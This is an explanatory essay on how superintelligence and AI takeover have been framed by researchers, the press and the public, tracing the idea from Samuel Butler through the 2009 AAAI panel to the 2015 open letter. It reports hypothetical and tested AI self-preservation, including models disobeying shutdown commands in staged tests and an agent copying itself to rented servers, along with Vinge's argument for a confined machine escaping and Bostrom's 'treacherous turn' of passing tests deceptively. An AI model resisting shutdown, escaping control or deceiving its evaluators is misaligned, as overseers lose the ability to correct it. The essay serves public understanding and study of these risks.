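# Superintelligent AI as science fiction or serious concern: how researchers, the press and the public have framed it

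## What is being argued about: superintelligence, takeover and framing

Superintelligence means an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The worry is that people might be unable to control such a system, and that machines would then decide what happens to the world. Novelists had the idea in the nineteenth century and film-makers have used it since, which is one reason many scientists and journalists long treated it as entertainment. By September 2026, researchers inside the leading AI companies were publicly warning of it and predicting when it might happen. Some people still think the worry is a fantasy, others think it is sound but distant, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same few words for different things.

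### Four terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in whom the machine has to outperform. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of the debate, requires it to be far better than humans in practically every field they care about. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go, doesn't qualify because it is superhuman at only one thing. The business magazine Fortune (2025) defined superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the entirety of humanity at most cognitive tasks". An example would be a system that could do all the work of a drug company,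 from the chemistry to the trial paperwork to the lawsuits, and do each part better than the best specialists alive. Genewein and colleagues point out that physical and mathematical limits would still constrain a superintelligence, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or build nanobots.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Suppose a company's software agent copies itself onto rented servers abroad. The engineers switch off the original, and the copies carry on. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions of the phrase and found no agreement. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists, among other things, a system that deviates from rules its operators set. Other definitions apply only where there is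 no clear path back to control. Some authors think it would take a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks only for a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard and costly to contain, though possible;
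- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as can be, such as human extinction.

Definitions of loss of control vary so widely that two people can disagree about whether it has already happened and both be right by their own definitions.

In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people hold decisive power over the world's future. This would not require robots, and it might not require violence. For example, governments might let AI systems run banks, power grids and armies because the systems do it better, until no government could take back control.

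Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Extinction risk covers only the first. If a worldwide dictatorship used AI surveillance to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. It would not be an AI takeover, because people would still be in charge.

### The film plot and the research argument

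In the usual film about AI, a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate or fear people, and attacks them. People fight back for years and generally win. *The Terminator* (1984) is the standard example. This plot needs an enemy whose motives the audience can recognise and a war the heroes have some chance of winning.

In the researchers' argument, a capable system pursues a goal that people did not intend, and it resists correction because being stopped would prevent it from reaching that goal. It does not need to hate people. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," and gave the example of an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam but has nothing against ants. A long war would also be unlikely if the system were far more capable than its opponents. Some fiction comes close to this argument. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer,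 HAL 9000, kills most of the crew because they are prepared to switch it off, which would endanger the mission.

One of the bluntest statements of the argument is MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. With the resistance to correction spelled out as a step of its own, the argument runs like this:

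1. AI ability will not stop at the human level.
2. Very capable systems will pursue goals, because people want AI that can carry a long task through and get round obstacles.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones people intended, because nobody can yet specify or check a system's goals reliably.
4. A system with such a goal has a reason to resist correction, since the goal goes unmet if people stop the system or change it. It has a similar reason to gather money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal.
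5. If a system far more capable than its overseers resists them, it will succeed, and people will lose control for good and perhaps die.

MIRI bases step 1 partly on hardware, since a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and partly on Go. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AI's progress there may not predict its progress at running a laboratory or a ministry. But Genewein and colleagues also doubt that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together.

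Some small experiments support step 3. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently, and its performance in training gave no sign of that. This is harmless in a game, and one point of dispute is how far it carries over to much larger systems.

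Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies step 4. He argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone builds one in, that there is no reason to do so, and that AI would have no desire to take control. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in 2018, that natural selection gave humans their urge to dominate and an AI need not share it. He also, in effect, disputed step 3 by arguing that a culture of engineering safety would keep designers from unleashing a malign system by accident.

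The usual reply is that step 4 does not depend on such a drive, because any unfinished task gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. This seems right, but it does not answer LeCun's point about design. Engineers may be able to build systems that do not pursue any goal hard enough to resist being switched off, or that treat human correction as part of the goal. Nobody has shown whether they can do this for a superintelligence. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which some models disobeyed direct commands to prevent their own shutdown or replacement. Anthropic had staged the scenarios, so the tests are decent evidence that the behaviour can arise but weak evidence of how often it would.

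Step 5 is open to doubt as well, since a system with limits might try and fail. The argument needs all five steps, so a critic needs to refute only one. Other worries would remain even then. Stix and colleagues think that a malfunction with no mistaken goal behind it could also cause loss of control once AI systems run enough important things.

### Frames and agendas

Most people meet this argument in the news rather than in the original, after someone has already chosen what to include. Communication researchers call the result of that choice a frame. The standard definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). Under it, a writer or speaker frames a subject by picking out some parts of it and giving them more "salience" (making them more noticeable or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do. Entman's example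 is American news coverage of the cold war, which presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them guilty of atheistic aggression, and offered US support for the other side as the remedy.

A frame's omissions may matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble on saving everyone. The share fell to 22 percent when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

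Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and says there is a one in ten chance of losing control of AI systems within ten years, and that governments should limit the training of such systems until someone can show they are safe. Four newsrooms report the story.

| Version and headline | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-like curiosity: "Is Skynet coming? Insider fears robot revolt" | A spooky prediction | A machine that wakes up | None, though the researcher comes across as eccentric | None |
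| Safety story: "AI firm can't be sure of its off switch, says engineer" | Control methods that lag behind the systems | Unreliable training and testing | Companies owe the public proof of safety | Inspections and limits on training |
| Business story: "Resignation clouds AI firm's share sale" | A threat to the firm's value | A race between rival companies | Managers owe investors candour | Disclosure |
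| Political fight: "Parties clash over AI doom claims" | Deadlock | Lobbying and party interest | Each side blames the other | Winning the vote |

All four stories could quote the researcher accurately, but only the safety story would give readers much help in judging whether one in ten is a sensible number. The political story can omit that question entirely, because the reporter's job there is to say who is winning.

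News coverage tends to mix these frames. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Fortune's report on it was both a political and a business story. It included poll results, a claim from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, and a list of the companies pursuing it.

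Sociologists call it a framing contest when people with a stake in an outcome promote rival frames. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of newspaper articles and social media posts. It describes three main contests, including one over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. A single term can also come to express a frame. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility. "Science fiction" seems to have worked this way for AI takeover, because anyone who raised the subject had to begin by explaining why it was not science fiction.

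Agenda-setting is a different kind of influence, which affects which issues people think are important rather than their opinions on those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested the idea on the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, which problems the government should concentrate on, and compared the answers with the news available to them. The correlation between how prominent the main issues were in major news items and how important they were to voters was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

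That figure is startling, but it covers only a handful of issues and treats the voters as a single group. McCombs and Shaw said that it does not prove the effect, and editors may have been following the same events and worries as their readers. The distinction still matters for AI. Many stories about superintelligence could raise its salience, meaning how high it ranks among people's concerns, without persuading anyone that a takeover is likely.

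### Whether the danger is real, and whether it is close

Coverage often treats these two questions as one, although the answers are largely independent. Someone can believe the danger is real but a century away, or expect superintelligence in five years and be confident that it will be safe. Whether the danger is real depends mostly on goals, correction and human defences (steps 2 to 5), and how close it is depends mostly on how soon AI passes the human level. In May 2023 some researchers dismissed existential risk from AI as science fiction on the ground that human-level AI was not coming soon, although a distant date does not show that the danger is unreal. In its 2025 explanation of superintelligence, Fortune reported that experts disagree on "when or if" it will arrive, with estimates running from the late 2020s to much later or never, but did not discuss whether its arrival would be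 dangerous.

The usual labels make this worse. Many authors use "near-term risks" for harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and misinformation, and "long-term risks" for those from superintelligence. In a review, Brundage (2015) praised Bostrom's book for raising the standard of work on "long-term AI risks". There was little reason to object to the label then, because most people who took superintelligence seriously thought it was decades away.

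Many no longer see superintelligence as a distant prospect. Genewein and colleagues write that in ten years human-level AI has gone from "far-fetched speculation" to something many of the largest AI organisations aim to build in the next decade. The Future of Life Institute says in its statement that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". MIRI wrote in 2024 that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. Stix and colleagues write of the "near- and longer-term threats" that loss of control could pose.

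So "near-term risk" can mean a biased hiring program today or superintelligence before 2030, and a minister who promises to put near-term risks first may mean either. "Long-term risk" is still used for superintelligence, though some researchers expect it this decade, and the term suggests that the matter can wait. It is clearer to use "near-term" only for risks expected within about ten years, and to call the harms that AI already causes "present harms".

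## 1863 to 2009: from Samuel Butler's novel to a panel of AI scientists

The idea that machines might come to rule people is older than the computer. It began as a joke about evolution, and over the next century and a half novelists and scientists borrowed it from each other so often that neither group can really claim it as its own. But when a panel of leading AI researchers examined the idea in 2009, they described it mainly as something the public had picked up from novels, films and futurists.

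### Butler and Čapek

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who signed himself "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied the theory to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the ocean steamship far faster than any animal had evolved, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler wrote that this power would one day be to them "what intellect has been to the human race".

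Butler expected machines to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, not to massacre them, because machines would need people to feed, mend and breed them. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The tone is satirical, but he has a fair point about dependence. People can lose the power to switch machines off, even if no machine resists, because they can no longer live without them.

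Butler reworked the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines after reading a scholar's warning. A visitor gets into trouble there for carrying a watch.

The play *R.U.R.* (1920), by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and the plot that later films would use. A company makes artificial workers and sells them around the world, until they revolt and kill almost everyone. Butler had imagined his machines as perfectly calm and without grievance, but Čapek's robots rebel much as an oppressed class might. The play is at least as much about labour as about technology.

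### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, read *Erewhon* in his teens. His mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 talk to a Manchester society, Turing asked his audience to assume such machines were possible and to look at the consequences. He argued that the machines would probably soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, as Butler had described. In a BBC broadcast the same year he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

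It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant this. In 1949, after he had told *The Times* that a machine might write sonnets, the *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably did not mean it "to be taken too seriously". The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, described the 1951 predictions as "comic-strip stuff". Turing liked to joke, and he enjoyed teasing intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable. But he made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests he was not only joking. In 1950 he also named one reason people had for not listening, the "heads in the sand" objection, which was that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope they are impossible.

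Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did more than Turing to explain how people might lose control of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger and flatly contradicted Butler because they assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. His counterexample was a draughts (checkers) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

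Wiener saw two problems with machines like this. First, they might work so fast that people would understand what they were doing only after they had finished, when it was too late to intervene. Second, they might pursue a goal that differed from what people wanted. If an army used war games to train a machine to decide when to launch missiles, and the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. In his milder example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and a huge stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

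Wiener illustrated the point with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a magic talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son, killed by machinery at work. Wiener's lesson was that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". MIRI published the same point 64 years later as step 3 of its argument. Wiener's reasoning does not rely on the story as evidence. The little evidence he had came from draughts, which was weak support for claims about war. He also expected people to keep an advantage at some level of thinking for a long time.

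### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave the idea its most influential form. His first version appeared in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

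The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It goes like this:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. This would be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
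5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault, because step 3 follows from the definition. Step 4 is less secure, because a machine that is better than people at design might still struggle to improve on itself, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Suppose each generation makes its successor 10 percent better. After 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as good as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never gets much past 21 percent. Which pattern to expect doesn't follow from Good's definition, but depends on facts about computing and research that nobody had in 1965.

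Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso in step 5 contains the whole problem of control.

Vernor Vinge, who worked on that proviso, was both a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. In a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. By "singularity" he meant the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He complained that Good had described the runaway process without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. A machine of that kind would be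 no more our tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. (This was a little unfair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959.)

Vinge argued that people could not keep such a machine safely locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He thought that building in strict rules, like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, would make a machine less capable, and competition would then favour the more dangerous models. In his view, laws against building such machines would also fail, because someone else would build them first. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

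The house example is persuasive about a clever prisoner who wants to get out, but it assumes that the machine would want to, which later critics such as LeCun deny. Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen. He noted that if single neurons did far more computing than most scientists believed, the hardware of the time might fall short of the human brain by a factor of ten billion. He also repeated a criticism by the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

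According to Vinge, science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the practical effects of the idea. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully from real technology could once set their wilder stories millions of years away. Now their most careful guesses ran into "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead, which made the distant future very hard to write about.

### The films, and a question from President Reagan

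Films reached far more people than Good's writing did. Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) featured the computer HAL 9000, and Good advised Kubrick on supercomputers for the film, according to *I. J. Good*, an online profile by You On AI. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. *The Terminator* (1984) spends only a few lines on why its defence computer, Skynet, turned on humanity. Most of the film is a chase, and audiences remembered the metal skeleton with red eyes.

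That picture persisted. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, wrote that more than half the time, the first response to any mention of advanced AI was "Oh, you mean like the *Terminator* movies", or else a reference to *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Engineers seem to have preferred friendlier robots. When the robotics researcher Omar Mubin and colleagues counted 121 mentions of famous fictional robots in engineering papers, only 21 were dystopian. The gentle rubbish-collecting robot WALL-E had 20 mentions and the Terminator had two.

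One film of the period, *WarGames* (1983), changed government policy. In it, a teenager dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War, which the computer keeps playing with the real missiles. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. Kaplan (2016) describes what happened next in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, drawing on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. At a White House meeting on arms talks the following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom were suppressing smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think".

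Vessey could answer so quickly because a few specialists had been worrying about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the think tank RAND, had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers, but the Pentagon's network builders ignored him. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* visited Ware to ask whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a line into the military's computer open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware had failed to get his warning through official channels, but it reached the president in the film.

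In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing government, business and even personal computers. Kaplan recounts that Congress thought this went too far and passed a law to override it.

The directive dealt with spies and hackers. It did not address the film's other danger, a machine that pursues a military goal in earnest when nobody meant it to, much as Wiener had described in *Science* 23 years before the film. This was probably because the officials who answered Reagan had first-hand evidence only of the first danger. The National Security Agency had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications for years, so its staff knew what foreign agencies could do in return, but no government had yet seen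 a computer pursue the wrong goal on that scale.

### The AAAI panel

By 2008 there was enough talk of a singularity for AI researchers to respond as a profession. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is their main scientific society in the United States. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members were among the best-known people in the field and included Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the Mojave desert in 2005, the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden.

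AAAI asked the panel, among other things, to review and respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The brief cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, as well as films and Asimov's laws, so the panel knew that the idea had a scientific history.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report that the two chairs published in August 2009, includes little of that history (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). Horvitz and Selman introduced the subject as "concerns expressed by lay people", popularised in science fiction for decades. They observed that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook more ordinary problems, and they wrote that fear of intelligent machines was "fueled by popular novels and movies". The only writers they named on the subject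 were Asimov and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist with a utopian view of the singularity. They said that panel members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but did not mention that its best-known author was a statistician who had worked with Turing.

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group that had studied these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to return attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Some of the panel's shorter-term worries, such as criminals or hostile governments using AI in malicious software, look sensible now.

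Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the scientists were comfortable. They came closest when discussing the choice of venue. The panel had met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. The biologists had faced fast-moving discoveries and a moratorium on some of their own research. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its researchers were openly a little disappointed by the pace. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2009 and a reason to think superintelligence was not close, but it has little bearing on whether people could control it.

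The panel was less dismissive than its advice on outreach implies. Its members felt that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted work to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely it was, which suggests that its low likelihood had not been firmly established.

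Panel members gave mixed answers when people later asked for their reasons, and two of the chairs were less sure than their proposed message implied. David McAllester, who had chaired the group on pace and control, replied by email that many people had supported the wording about low likelihood. He himself thought that nobody should rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades, and he was doing all he could to bring one about. Horvitz, who had chaired the whole panel, told a radio interviewer that expecting one of the virtual receptionists of the time to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. Asked whether that made the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings.

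The press coverage collected on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page includes a *New York Times* article of 25 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Anyone who read only that headline would have believed roughly the opposite of what the panel concluded.

### Whether an origin in fiction matters

Many people have dismissed the idea of machines taking control by saying "that's just science fiction", though Horvitz and Selman did not claim that loss of control was impossible because novelists had written about it. The dismissal rests on two premises, that the idea comes from science fiction and that ideas from science fiction are false, or at least too unlikely to deserve attention. If both are true, we can ignore the idea.

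The first premise is about half right. Butler was a satirist, and Turing and Wiener both cited him. But Wiener based his argument on a program that played draughts, Good's five steps contain no story, and scientists also influenced film-makers.

The second premise is false as stated. *WarGames* was fiction, but the weakness it showed in military computers was real. H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that if a storyteller wrote about the sober possibility of human extinction, every reviewer in London would call the theme impossible. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating an idea's origin as if it settled whether the idea is true.

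Two weaker versions of the argument are more plausible. One is that science fiction has a poor track record. Its time machines and alien invasions never arrived, so a claim known only from science fiction probably won't come true. That seems a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the claim, but it counts for much less once there is an argument for the claim to examine.

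The other version is about why people believe things. If a man fears an AI takeover only because he saw *The Terminator* when he was twelve, his fear is not evidence of the danger, since the film would have frightened him just as much if the danger were nonsense. On this point the panel had good grounds for discounting popular anxiety. But showing that one reason for a belief is bad doesn't refute the belief, and the other reasons still have to be checked. Someone who had worked through Good's argument and found it convincing would have no cause to change their mind on learning that other people's fears came from films.

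Still, believers cannot use fiction as support. Yudkowsky objected to this even though he thinks the danger is real. Authors invent events and choose them because they make a good story, so a film like *The Matrix* is not even weak evidence that a robot uprising could happen.

Stories also mislead because detail makes them feel likely, even though each added detail lowers their probability. A plot with ten independent turns, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of happening as told. By the same arithmetic, if each of the five steps in MIRI's argument were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a one in three chance of being true. That chance is still alarming, but it is well below MIRI's own confidence in the conclusion.

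Bostrom had described a related error in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity might end. He called it good-story bias, the tendency to find a scenario plausible because it would make a good story. *Good-Story Bias*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of a disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning. Such a disaster would make a boring film, so we have seldom seen one and rarely think of it.

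The bias can push people towards too much fear or too little. Someone who judges by films will overrate a long war against robots and underrate a quiet loss of control. A sceptic can make the same mistake by showing that the robot war is absurd and stopping there. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues agree in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the robot rebellion is science fiction, but they find a different danger plausible, a machine that is indifferent to people, which criticism of the film plot does not address.

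## 2010 to 2022: how the concern entered AI research

In January 2015 Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, told a private conference in Puerto Rico that opinion among AI researchers was shifting. Selman recalled in his slides, titled *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had wanted careful study of AI's future but had seen no great urgency. At the time, warnings came from outside the field, and researchers thought them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, according to Selman, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. He didn't say how many had changed their minds, and his audience had come to discuss the subject, but as a co-chair of the sceptical panel he had little reason to exaggerate the change.

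### Selman's reasons

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. AI researchers had long written reasoning, search and planning programs that needed a description of their surroundings from some other source. A planning program could work out how to carry a tray round a chair if it had the chair's position, but no program could reliably find the chair. Selman described even the car that won the 2005 desert race as driving around "blind". Once software could recognise objects and speech, all those older techniques became more useful because researchers could connect them to the real world.

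Perception improved because of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units on examples instead of giving them rules. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but researchers had lacked computing power and data, both by several orders of magnitude. In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, won a contest to name the objects in new ones. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

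Selman took the success of deep learning as evidence for the "hardware hypothesis" of the roboticist Hans Moravec, roughly the view that machines lagged behind people mainly because they lacked computing power. If so, much of the remaining progress might come from buying more computers. Selman also admitted that the field had not predicted the advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This cast doubt on the 2009 panel's reassurance, which had depended partly on its sense of how fast AI was progressing.

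The other two reasons were human data and money. Many people online had labelled pictures and text, which gave machines access to the categories people use. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also paying for engineering teams on a scale new to the field.

These are all reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but Selman also saw large gaps, especially in common sense. He gave a test sentence from the AI researcher Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Programs in 2015 generally could not tell, as a person can at once, that the table was made of Styrofoam. By 2020 the best language models solved about nine in ten such puzzles.

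Some people in the field had worried much earlier. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. So Selman was probably right that the people speaking up came from outside the field, but not everyone in it privately dismissed the risk.

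### An article, a book and a letter

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek responded to a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine with an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss such machines as "mere science fiction", and that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine that did so might improve itself in the way Good had described. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and only promise to leave the lights on.

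The point about physics is sound, but it supports only the claim that superintelligence is possible, not the estimate of "a few decades". Three of the four authors were physicists, which made it easy for AI researchers to treat the article as another warning from outside the field. Russell was harder to dismiss because he had co-written the standard AI textbook.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two months later. Most of its ideas were already in circulation, and Khatchadourian (2015), in the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, judged that its contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas. Bostrom argued that if a system has a goal its makers would object to, and can work out that they are still able to switch it off, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. He called this the "treacherous turn". If he was right,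 good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe system of this kind would pass them too. A critic can reply that systems would probably deceive clumsily before they could do it well, and that engineers would catch them at that stage. That seems plausible if abilities grow slowly, but much less so in an intelligence explosion.

The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it. Khatchadourian noticed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI, at a time when robots could still barely open doors. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, said the debate was really about religion.

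The Puerto Rico conference brought some of these people together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded the press and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission. The scientific committee included Selman, Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind. Selman spoke in the same session as Bostrom, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had helped to pay for the event. Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

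An open letter followed within days. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the letter had more than 70 signatories on 11 January. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, and also Etzioni.

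The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". LeCun could sign it while denying that AI would ever want control, and Etzioni could sign it and still object to comparisons with Frankenstein. The signatures are therefore good evidence that researchers had come to see safety as a proper subject of research, but almost no evidence that they expected AI to take over.

The stronger claims were in the research agenda attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It divided the technical work into four areas. Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security means preventing intruders from manipulating the system, and control means being able to correct it after it has started work. The agenda's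 example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its dirt container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

Russell and colleagues then used the same four headings for AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, so a reader who accepted the vacuum cleaner example could see superintelligence as part of the same subject. Under "control", they wrote that a system choosing the best way to finish a task would naturally avoid being stopped, which is step 4 of MIRI's argument in engineering terms. They proposed work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction.

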